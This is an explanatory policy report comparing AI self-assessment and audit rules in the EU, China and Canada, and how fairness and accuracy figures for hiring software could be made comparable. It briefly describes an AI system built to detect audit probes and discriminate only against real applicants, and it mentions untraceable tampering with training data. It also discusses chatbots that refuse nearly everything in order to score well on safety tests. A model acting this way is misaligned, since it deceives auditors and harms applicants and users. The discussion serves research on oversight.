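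This suggests that a column of fairness figures in a register might do little by itself, because many employers will look first at price and accuracy. The agency could follow Euro NCAP and withhold a high overall rating from any hiring product whose shortlisting ratio fell below a certain level. That would bring back something like the pass mark that Grabowicz and colleagues wanted to avoid, but a firm that missed it could still sell its software. Alternatively, legislators could make discrimination expensive for employers, who would then have their own reasons to read the figures.

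## Which laws already require developers to assess their own systems?

Several laws require parts of what Grabowicz and colleagues propose, but none yet requires all of it. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check them before sale, but will let developers choose most of the tests. China's rules specify how many questions a chatbot's developer should put to it and what share of the answers must be acceptable. In Canada, every federal body that automates decisions about people must publish a risk score for the system, but the score comes from a questionnaire filled in by officials who use the system and may not have built it.

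### The EU's self-assessment

The hiring firm will have to follow the very short procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu has four points, one of which only introduces the other three.

The developer first checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which lists 13 things the system must cover. These include procedures for testing the product before, during and after development, rules for handling data, a way of reporting serious incidents, and a record of which managers are responsible for what. A 2026 amendment allows small and medium-sized companies to meet some of these requirements in a simplified form if they have no partner or linked enterprises.

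Next, the firm checks the product's technical documentation to see whether the product meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, training data, the documentation itself, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and security. The documentation must include signed and dated test reports and the metrics the firm used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. At the hiring firm, somebody would read that the product shortlists women at 0.67 times the rate for men and have to decide whether this is good enough.

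Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the product's purpose, but the Act gives no numerical threshold to compare theirs with. As with capAI, a firm that set a lenient threshold would therefore pass its own test, though it might later have to defend that threshold to an authority.

In the last part of Annex VI, the firm verifies that its design and development process and its post-market monitoring match the documentation. If the documentation describes a model trained on applications from 2019 to 2024, but the engineers later added a batch from one large customer, the firm should notice the discrepancy at this step.

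Post-market monitoring means collecting data on how a product performs once customers are using it, so before the first sale there is only a plan to check. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for these plans. The European Union removed that power in 2026 to give developers more flexibility, and the Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The change will suit firms that already have a good monitoring system, but it will make it harder to compare what two makers of hiring software learn from their customers.

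The assessment in Annex VI is mostly an examination of paperwork. Testing happens earlier, during development, and nobody has to repeat it for the assessment. The assessor can be the same engineer who built the product or wrote the documentation, and doesn't have to write an account of how the assessment went. A conscientious firm could fill these gaps with capAI's 40 items or the interviews in SMACTR, but once the documentation exists, the annex can be completed carelessly in an afternoon.

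However, producing that documentation takes a lot of work, and an authority can ask for it for ten years after the product goes on sale. The threat of a later inspection probably does more to keep the firm honest than anything in Annex VI.

### The declaration, the CE mark and the register

After the assessment, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and keeps it for ten years. Under Article 47, the declaration identifies the product, states that it complies with the Act, and lists any standards the firm relied on.

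The developer then adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. For software, the mark can be digital, as long as users can find it easily in the interface. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A mark without a number therefore means the developer assessed the product itself. Few employers are likely to know this, and developers have no reason to tell them.

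The hiring firm's last step is to register its product in the EU database. The entry describes the product's purpose, the data it uses and roughly how it works. It also lists the countries where the product is on sale and includes copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions may be the most useful part for an employer, because Article 13 requires them to state the product's level of accuracy, the metric used and, when appropriate, how well the product performs for particular groups of people.

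An employer might well find a figure for women and men in the register if the developer considers one appropriate. A competing developer might report a different measure or decide that its product doesn't need group figures. The test reports stay with the developers.

Some systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk are exempt from these duties because they pose no significant risk. A tool that only converts CVs into a uniform layout would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants does not, because it profiles people. The developer decides whether its system is exempt, but must document its reasoning before sale and still register the system.

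In 2026 the European Union simplified these entries by deleting two fields, including a short summary of the developer's grounds for claiming the exemption. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will see only which exemption the developer claimed. This looks like a poor trade, because the developer has to write the reasoning down anyway, so the change saves it very little work, and the public loses the easiest way to spot a doubtful claim.

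### When a developer needs a notified body

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, such as exam scoring and credit checks. Of these, only biometric systems can need a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance (for example, cameras that pick a face out of a crowd), sort people into categories, or infer their emotions. Some biometric uses are never assessed because the EU bans them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes emotion recognition in workplaces in its list of banned practices.

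The developer of a permitted biometric system must have a notified body assess it unless the developer fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

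For AI inside a regulated product, such as software that guides a surgical robot, the law on that product determines who assesses it. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, manufacturers keep this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union has moved machinery out of the main part of the Act, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

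Under the amendment, the Commission's AI Office also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the developer pays. It has less to gain from pleasing the developer, because the developer can't take its business elsewhere. The arrangement will cover few products at first, and no hiring software that the Act lets its developer assess, but it could be a useful model if legislators ever extend outside assessment.

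### The new timetable

None of these duties binds the hiring firm yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Sources date the regulation's adoption differently because it passed through several stages. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Parliament's vote to 16 June. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, uses the signing date. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

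The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act. In its view, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management. That standard helps the hiring firm with the part of Annex VI that concerns its own organisation, but the firm has no finished standard for judging whether its product is accurate enough or its training data suitable. The later dates aren't conditional on the standards, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the missing standards still haven't been published.

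A less noticed exemption may weaken the Act for longer than the delay will. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. According to the European Union, if the first unit of a type and model is sold before the duties begin, later units are exempt too. If the hiring firm sells one copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years without assessing it. The exemption has a fixed end only for systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

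The exemption could encourage a firm to rush a product out before the deadline, or to put off retraining a biased model because the new version would need a full assessment. Most software changes often enough that it will probably lose the exemption anyway. But the products that keep it longest will be the ones that nobody improves, and some of those will most need an audit.

### China's numerical test

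China's rules are narrower than the EU's but much more exact. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, measures the government adopted in 2023 require companies to file a public generative AI service with the authorities if the service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. Software that only ranks CVs is exempt because it generates no content, but the hiring firm would probably have to file a public chatbot that advised jobseekers.

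The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out the tests. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the state regards as violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism and spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by gender, age or health. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, and seriously inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

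To find out how often its chatbot produces such content, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer has some freedom in distributing the rest. It should update the bank every month.

| What the developer checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
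|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for checking by people; 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% acceptable in both checks |
| Refusal of questions the model should not answer | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Willingness to answer legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data free of illegal or harmful content | None | 4,000 items for checking by people; 10% of the data for checking by software | At least 96% acceptable to people and 98% to software |

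Testing for unnecessary refusals is a good idea because a developer could otherwise get an excellent safety score by building a chatbot that refused almost everything. The questions that the chatbot should answer have to cover topics such as China's history and political system, ethnicity, gender and health. For example, a careers chatbot might have to refuse to write a job advertisement that excludes women but answer a question about maternity leave.

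The Standardization Administration of China sets the number of questions but lets developers write them. One developer can write 50 difficult questions about gender discrimination and another can write 50 easy ones, so their scores are less comparable than they look. A chatbot that scores 97% on easy questions may be worse than one that scores 91% on hard ones.

A chatbot can also pass overall despite failing completely on one risk. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in a question bank concern gender discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave a sexist answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. A separate threshold for each risk would solve this problem but would require larger samples.

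Chance also affects results near the threshold. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 90% on about one in six random samples of 1,000. A developer that drew several samples and kept the best would be much more likely to pass, so an auditor would want to know how many it had drawn.

The discrimination tests also differ from the shortlisting ratio in that they measure whether a chatbot's text is discriminatory. This is weak evidence of whether a system treats people unequally when it makes decisions, since a model could write faultlessly about equal opportunity and still rank women's CVs lower.

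The legal force of these numbers is a little unclear. The 90% threshold for generated content is in the main text of the standard, but the sizes of the question banks, the sampling rules and the other thresholds in the table come from an appendix marked "for reference". The Standardization Administration of China lists the whole document, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), as a recommended standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. Developers including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

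### From self-assessment to filing

The standard matters in practice because it is linked to filing. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. An earlier version, from February 2024, was meant for companies "carrying out safety assessments", who had to submit the assessment report when they filed, according to the copy of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The current standard is also meant as a reference for third-party evaluators, so a developer can get outside help with its assessment.

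A company files its generative service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The law firm partners and associates Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *China Trends and Developments* that it must separately file the algorithm with the central office. Products without a generative function need at most the algorithm filing. If a company builds its chatbot on a model that another company has already filed, it registers with the local office through a simpler process.

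The standard does not specify which tests officials should repeat, but officials do run some of their own. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were putting batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects, to the models of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and reviewing training data. That would be a real check on a developer's figures, and the EU's self-assessment has no equivalent before sale. But its usefulness against other risks, such as discrimination, depends on what the officials ask, and a developer that expects mainly political questions will prepare for those.

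The number of services that have completed the national filing has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 by the end of 2025, 446 of them completed that year. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that rely on models already filed. These latest official figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Services completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

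This is some evidence that a public authority can process many self-assessments, which the scheme proposed by Grabowicz and colleagues would also require. It is weaker evidence that the assessments are good, because the totals include only services that completed the process. They don't show how many developers failed, or how often officials' results differed from those the developer had reported.

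Users learn even less, because a company has to prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, but not the test results. A jobseeker who looked up the careers chatbot could confirm that it had gone through the process, but couldn't tell whether it scored 90% or 99%.

### Canada's public questionnaire

A Canadian Treasury Board directive requires federal institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they use software to make, or help to make, administrative decisions. Private companies have no such duty, even when they develop the software. The government publishes nearly everything about the assessment, but it measures how much harm a system could do rather than how well the system works.

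If a federal department buys the hiring firm's product to screen applicants for government jobs, the department's officials answer the questionnaire, not the firm's engineers. Some questions raise the risk score, such as how much a decision affects people's rights or livelihoods and whether it can be reversed. Others give credit for precautions, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias. The officials will often need the firm's help with technical questions, and may have to take its word for the answers.

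The tool converts the answers into one of four impact levels. A system with up to 25% of the possible risk points is at Level I, one with up to 50% at Level II, one with up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. This could bring a hiring system with a score of 55% down from Level III to Level II.

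From Level II upwards, the department needs a review by a qualified expert, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Officials who want to avoid these requirements have a reason to understate the system's risks in the questionnaire. But they must publish the results before the system goes into use, so an applicant, a trade union or a journalist can read and challenge the answers.

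Every department answers the same questions, so the scores can be compared, unlike the EU's self-assessments. But two hiring products used for the same jobs, with the same precautions, would probably get the same score even if one of them shortlisted far fewer women. The score would help a department decide how carefully to supervise its hiring software, but it would be almost useless for choosing which software to use.

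### Compulsion, fixed tests and publication

| | EU AI Act, for hiring software | China's filing rules, for public chatbots | Canada's impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Filing is; the standard itself is a recommendation | Yes, for federal institutions |
| Is the test fixed? | No; the developer sets its own metrics and limits | Partly; the developer writes the questions | The questionnaire is, but it doesn't measure performance |
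| Are the results public? | Partly; through the instructions for use | No; only a name and a filing number | Yes; the answers and the score |

These assessments are compulsory in different senses in China, the EU and Canada. A Chinese developer must satisfy officials before it can offer a chatbot to the public, so officials can block a launch. In the EU, a firm selling hiring software approves its own product for sale, though an authority may fine it afterwards. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Canadian officials follow an internal government rule, and the main consequence of ignoring it is embarrassment.

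None of the three gives an employer a standard test result for each product. China comes closest to prescribing the test but keeps the results from the public. Canada is the most open, but its score leaves out the product's performance. New York City's hiring law prescribes a test and requires publication, but relies on an independent auditor. A law that combined China's numerical thresholds with Canada's publication rules would be quite close to what Grabowicz and colleagues want, provided it also prescribed the questions or test data.

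A law can both specify the tests and require the results to be published. China's secrecy is a political choice, since a regulator could publish a score even when the law sets a 90% threshold. The EU's tests are open-ended largely because one law has to cover a wide range of products. No single measure suits exam marking, credit scoring and hiring, but legislators could ask an agency to write one for each.

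### Self-assessment in other countries

Elsewhere, rules on testing AI also tend to rely on the organisation under scrutiny. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places such as the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It left out the United States and China because it focused on places with no developer at the technical frontier. Of 136 provisions, 90 involved self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent party.

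Schwab and colleagues counted only rules about general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, so a law about hiring software would usually be excluded. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and a country that divides one duty among ten sections of a law can add more to the total than a country with a single strict rule. The figures therefore don't show that two thirds of the world's AI rules require developers to audit themselves.

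Only 22% of the provisions in the survey, across all areas of governance, are in binding law. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on evaluation or verification, but those in Chile and Nigeria were still only proposals, and Japan and Kenya had no binding rules of this kind. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The provisions usually rely on self-assessment, and it is usually voluntary.

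South Korea comes closest to being an exception. Its 2025 framework law on AI requires a broad category of businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. Schwab and colleagues count these duties as risk assessment, which involves identifying serious harms that a model might cause, and not as evaluation, which involves measuring what it does. A law can require extensive risk assessment without requiring any measurement. The hiring firm would be assessing risk if it wrote down that its product might disadvantage women, and evaluating the product if it counted how many women the product shortlisted.

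Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would also require developers to assess risks, but none had passed by 30 July 2026, when the survey's data collection ended. Regulators may learn little even from a binding duty to assess, because fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the survey require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

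## How can audits run by different developers be made comparable?

Suppose a law required every maker of hiring software to publish its product's impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. An employer that compared two products and bought the one with the higher ratio might choose badly, because two honestly reported ratios can differ for reasons unrelated to the software.

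### Two ratios that nobody can rank

In an invented example, Tool A shortlists 90 of 300 women and 120 of 300 men, so its selection rates are 30% and 40% and its impact ratio is 0.75. Tool B shortlists 48 of 120 women and 50 of 100 men, which gives rates of 40% and 50% and a ratio of 0.80. Tool B looks better, and it only just meets the 80% rule of thumb that Tool A misses.

However, a different batch of applicants would have produced different ratios. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If a tool selects a of n₁ women and b of n₂ men, and its ratio is r, the standard formula for the two ends of the interval is:

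exp( ln(r) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂) )

For Tool A, the square root is about 0.113 and the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.94. For Tool B, which had far fewer applicants, the square root is 0.15 and the interval runs from 0.60 to 1.07. Tool B might therefore disadvantage women badly or slightly favour them. The 80% threshold lies inside both intervals, so neither tool has clearly passed or failed.

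Intervals can overlap a little even when two products differ, so it is safer to test the difference directly. Tool B's ratio is 1.07 times Tool A's, but the interval for that comparison runs from 0.74 to 1.54. With separate groups of applicants, each developer would need about 5,800 women and 5,800 men to distinguish a gap this small from chance, and few start-ups will have that many.

### Eight things to fix in advance

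More applicants would narrow the intervals, but the comparison would still be unfair because each developer used its own applicants. For example, a tool might shortlist 50% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, whatever their sex. If half the women and half the men have experience, the tool's impact ratio is 1. If 20% of the women and 60% of the men have experience, it shortlists 26% of women and 38% of men, and its ratio falls to 0.68.

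The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The ratio is 0.80 if the cut-off lets through half the men, but 0.63 if it lets through only a tenth of them. A developer that tested its product with a low cut-off would therefore get a better figure without changing the software.

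*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists many such choices behind the ratios that New York City's hiring law requires. Several of its authors work for BABL AI, a firm that does these audits. For example, somebody has to decide whether "selected" means that an applicant got an interview or got the job. In one scenario, the software displays candidates over several pages and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page, so an auditor might reasonably count only those candidates as selected.

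| What to fix | How two hiring products could differ if the rules leave it open |
|---|---|
| Intended use | One ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, the other for management posts |
| Formula | One developer compares interview rates, the other compares hiring rates |
| Test data | One uses its customers' past applicants, the other uses invented CVs |
| Groups | One reports only on women and men, the other also on ethnic groups |
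| Procedure | One shortlists the top tenth, the other the top half |
| Sample size | One tests 220 applicants, the other 12,000 |
| Treatment of uncertainty | One publishes an interval, the other a bare ratio |
| System version | One tests the version on sale, the other a version from before the last update |

Some of these conditions conflict. Dividing applicants into more groups can reveal discrimination against, say, older Black women, but it also leaves fewer people in each group. In a group of 12, one extra selection changes the selection rate by more than eight percentage points. A standard therefore has to state how large a group must be before the developer reports a ratio for it.

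Published AI results rarely meet even the simplest of these conditions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models, mostly from public tests of language models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result.

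When different organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues note that their threshold ignores chance variation, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. But people published these results voluntarily and often wanted others to compare them. A legal duty to publish would not make results more comparable unless it also specified the test settings.

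### What a common test set would fix

An agency could send both developers the same 6,000 CVs and tell them to shortlist the best fifth. The mix of applicants, the groups, the sample size and the cut-off would be identical, so any difference in the ratios would come from the software or from chance. Chance would also matter less, because a batch that happened to include unusually well-qualified women would improve both tools' ratios, and part of the error would cancel out in the comparison.

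The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme of this kind in July 2026. Kelley's (2026) *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that the AI Technology Evaluation grades models on data that NIST supplies only for this purpose. The models have not seen the data beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the programme will begin with models that process both images and text. NIST is therefore using the method required for the test that an employer needs, but it has not built that test.

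A common test set makes results comparable but less relevant to any one buyer. A hospital recruiting nurses wants to know how the software treats nurses, but the agency's CVs may include very few from nurses. Grabowicz and colleagues want test data to be as close as possible to real use, including its "messiness", and suggest updating it every year. Annual updates would make the data more realistic, but a ratio from the 2027 data would not be strictly comparable with one from 2026.

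Accuracy is harder to standardise than the impact ratio. The agency can calculate the ratio if it knows which CVs belong to women and which to men, but for accuracy it also needs to know who should have been shortlisted, and no neutral source can supply that. Past managers' decisions may reflect prejudice, and if a panel of recruiters labelled the CVs instead, the accuracy figure would measure agreement with the panel.

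### How much does a postcode count?

An impact ratio can show that a tool shortlists fewer women, but not why. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore also want developers to report input influence measures, which estimate how much each piece of information about an applicant contributed to the result. They name two common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to one applicant's details and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

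Suppose a tool gives applicants an average score of 50 and gives Maria 52, using only her experience and her postcode. Her expected score would be 60 based on her experience alone and 46 based on her postcode alone. Adding experience first raises the score by 10, and then postcode lowers it by 8. Adding postcode first lowers the score by 4, and then experience raises it by 6. SHAP averages each factor's effect across the two orders, which gives +8 for experience and −6 for postcode. These add up to +2, the difference between Maria's score and the average.

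With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order of adding them. The influence of an input i is the average of v(S with i) − v(S), where S is the set of inputs added before i and v(S) is the tool's expected score when only those inputs are known. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so software usually estimates the average.

SHAP works out an expected score by filling in the missing details from a set of other applicants. Two developers who used their own customers' applicants would get different influence values even for identical models. Grabowicz and colleagues would have every developer use the agency's test data for this step. The register would hold the values for each CV and the overall averages, so a product that relied unusually heavily on postcodes would stand out. The averages have to ignore plus and minus signs, or a postcode that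 helped half the applicants and hurt the other half would appear to have no influence.

Many newer hiring tools use a language model that reads the whole CV, rather than taking postcode or ethnicity as separate inputs. Auditors can still extract those details, change them and see whether the decision changes. Grabowicz and colleagues compare this to experiments in which researchers sent employers CVs that differed only in whether the applicant's first name sounded Black or white.

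A low value for postcode is weak evidence of fairness, because a developer can delete the postcode and keep the applicant's school, which may carry much of the same information about ethnicity. The proposal therefore calls for comparing products on both the protected characteristic and inputs that correlate with it.

Developers can also manipulate the measures, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial applicants, made by combining details from different people or changing details at random. Many of these applicants look odd, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. A dishonest developer can train its software to recognise odd applicants and treat them fairly while discriminating against real ones. Grabowicz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want agencies to consider it when they design audits. Influence measures are therefore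 better for deciding which products to inspect than for clearing a product of discrimination.

### Percentiles can exaggerate small differences

Most employers would find a table of ratios, intervals and influence values hard to read. The percentile scores that Grabowicz and colleagues suggest are easier, and employers can understand them without knowing the underlying measure.

Percentile ranks also don't show how far apart the products are. If 20 hiring tools had accuracies from 81.0% to 82.9% in steps of 0.1 points, the best would be in the top 5% and the worst in the bottom 5%, even though the worst would make only about two more mistakes per 100 applicants. If the agency tested each tool on 1,000 CVs, the margin of error for each figure would be about 2.4 points either way. A second test could easily reverse much of the ranking, so a firm might lose customers purely by chance.

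The register could avoid this by grouping products whose results are too close to rank reliably, and always printing the raw figure beside the group. Developers would probably dislike sharing first place with eight competitors, but a ranking that changes at random every year gives them no useful incentive, since a firm could improve its product and still drop several places.

### Standards for process and standards for measurement

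Audit rules are either process standards or measurement standards. A process standard sets out what an organisation has to do, such as write a test plan, name a person responsible and keep records. A measurement standard defines a quantity and how to measure it. SMACTR and capAI are closer to process standards, so neither produces comparable figures.

By October 2026, only one European standard for the AI Act was ready, a process standard on quality management. Others in preparation cover risk management, datasets, bias, and accuracy and robustness. The risk management standard will presumably let developers set their own limits, as Article 9 of the Act does. The standards on bias and accuracy are the most likely to define common formulas. They are less likely to contain thresholds, because they have to apply to every high-risk use.

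Developers that use the same formula may still run different tests. Grabowicz and colleagues cite ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021, an international technical report that describes methods for assessing bias in AI-aided decisions. Technical reports don't impose requirements, so a developer can pick the method that suits it. The AI Act's preamble does ask the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. An employer comparing products would gain more from one such benchmark for hiring than from another standard on record-keeping.

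NIST has begun to write general guidance on running tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces its draft, AI 800-2, which NIST released in January 2026 for comment until 31 March. The draft covers language model tests that a computer runs and scores, from choosing a test to reporting the results. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) says the draft advises evaluators to specify what they are measuring and how they will use the results, to report confidence intervals or standard errors, and not to claim more than the test supports.

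Following this guidance would have prevented the hasty comparison of Tool A and Tool B. But it is voluntary, and evaluators still choose their own benchmarks, so it makes each report easier to interpret without making the reports comparable.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper distinguishes how evaluators obtain a model's answers from how they score them. It recommends always scoring every model the same way. The instructions given to each model may vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

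For hiring software, it is probably better to let each product run with the instructions its developer wrote, because employers buy those as part of the product. The agency would standardise only the CVs, the cut-off and the scoring. If it standardised the instructions too, it would be comparing the underlying language models, and two of the products might well use the same one.

Audits of language models are also hard to compare because a model can give different answers to the same question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five attempts at each task. Of two models with the same accuracy, one might always fail the same tasks, which users could learn to avoid, while the other might fail different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers want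 repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and criticise NIST's draft for treating the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Software that shortlists an applicant on Monday and rejects the same CV on Tuesday treats her arbitrarily, even if its average ratio is excellent. A later NIST report, AI 800-3, offers a way to analyse repeated tests. NIST applied statistical models to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and could separate different sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question was. An agency could use the same technique to find out how much of the gap between two hiring tools comes from the particular CVs it chose.

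### Who would keep the measures up to date?

Specifying a test in law makes results comparable, but the test may soon be out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing static standards is harmful, because it produces many inconsistent documents that developers ignore and new technology makes outdated. Their main example is ChatGPT, which gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images within about a year. An audit standard written for the first version would not have covered most of these changes.

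Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to write and revise auditing methods, like the boards that set accounting standards. Developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI systems would all have a say in it. They also want auditors to examine how a developer collected its data and trained its system, much as drug regulators inspect factories as well as pills, because someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the final model.

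The case for constantly revising audits is strongest for general-purpose models. Hiring software also changes, but auditors still need to check whether it shortlists women as often as men. The impact ratio, which compares those rates, has been in use for decades. A board could keep that formula for many years and regularly replace the CVs used in the test.

Whenever the board changed a measure, new results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. It could limit the disruption by labelling each edition with its year and having developers report both the old and new measures for a while. Deciding who sits on the board is a harder problem. Lam and colleagues note concerns that companies will shape auditing standards in their own interest. A permanent board would give large developers a continuing opportunity to do this, because they can spare far more experts for committee work than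 a trade union or a group representing disabled applicants.

### What happened when banks measured the same portfolio

Banking regulators have tried relying on firms' own calculations. Large banks may use internal models, with their supervisors' approval, to estimate how risky their assets are. The result is a figure called risk-weighted assets, and the bank must hold capital in proportion to it. A bank with a lower figure can hold less capital, so banks have a reason to prefer optimistic models.

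Banks reported different levels of risk, but outsiders could not tell whether the assets or the models were responsible. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, therefore had 15 internationally active banks apply their models to the same hypothetical trading portfolios, and published the results in January 2013 (Basel Committee, 2013). In December, it followed up with more representative and more complex positions, and again found significant variation between the models' outputs (Basel Committee, 2013). The European Banking Authority ran a similar exercise in parallel and described it in its own report.

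These banks followed detailed rules and needed professional supervisors to approve their models, yet their results still varied widely. Makers of hiring software, with looser rules and no advance approval, would probably differ at least as much. In the second exercise, variation typically increased with the complexity of the position the banks were modelling. If AI follows the same pattern, developers' figures for a simple CV ranker may be easier to align than those for a system that interviews candidates.

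The hypothetical portfolios worked like a common set of CVs. By holding the assets constant, the Basel Committee could attribute the remaining differences to modelling. The Committee warned that such portfolios reveal only potential variation, since no bank held them. Invented CVs have the same weakness. A tool that treats women badly in the agency's test might do little harm among its customers' actual applicants, and the reverse could also happen.

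Regulators kept internal models but limited their effect. In December 2017 the Committee agreed an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure given by the standard formulas. If the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

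An AI regulator could adopt the same compromise. The hiring firm could keep testing its product on its own customers' applicants, which might be more realistic, but would also have to run the agency's test. If the firm's test gave a ratio of 0.95 and the agency's gave 0.75, the rules could limit how far the published figure could exceed 0.75. This would keep some of the benefit of a developer's knowledge while limiting what it could gain by choosing flattering data. The floor works for banks partly because both calculations express risk in the same unit, so the agency would first have to define the ratio for all developers.

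### Where uniform measures fit badly

Some people who work on AI measurement doubt that common tests are the right aim. NIST wrote in a draft on its own research that it does not believe a single meaningful metric or method could measure all of AI. Another NIST draft offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, as an alternative to what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

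Grabowicz and colleagues largely agree about AI as a whole, and would set separate measures for each intended use. They give the example of programmes that provide extra care to the sickest patients. Suppose that 30% of Black patients and 20% of white patients need the extra care. A tool that selected exactly the right people would have an impact ratio of 0.67, and would look discriminatory by the 80% rule. Improving its ratio would mean refusing care to people who need it or giving it to people who don't. For self-driving cars, they suggest measuring the distance driven without a crash in conditions typical of human driving.

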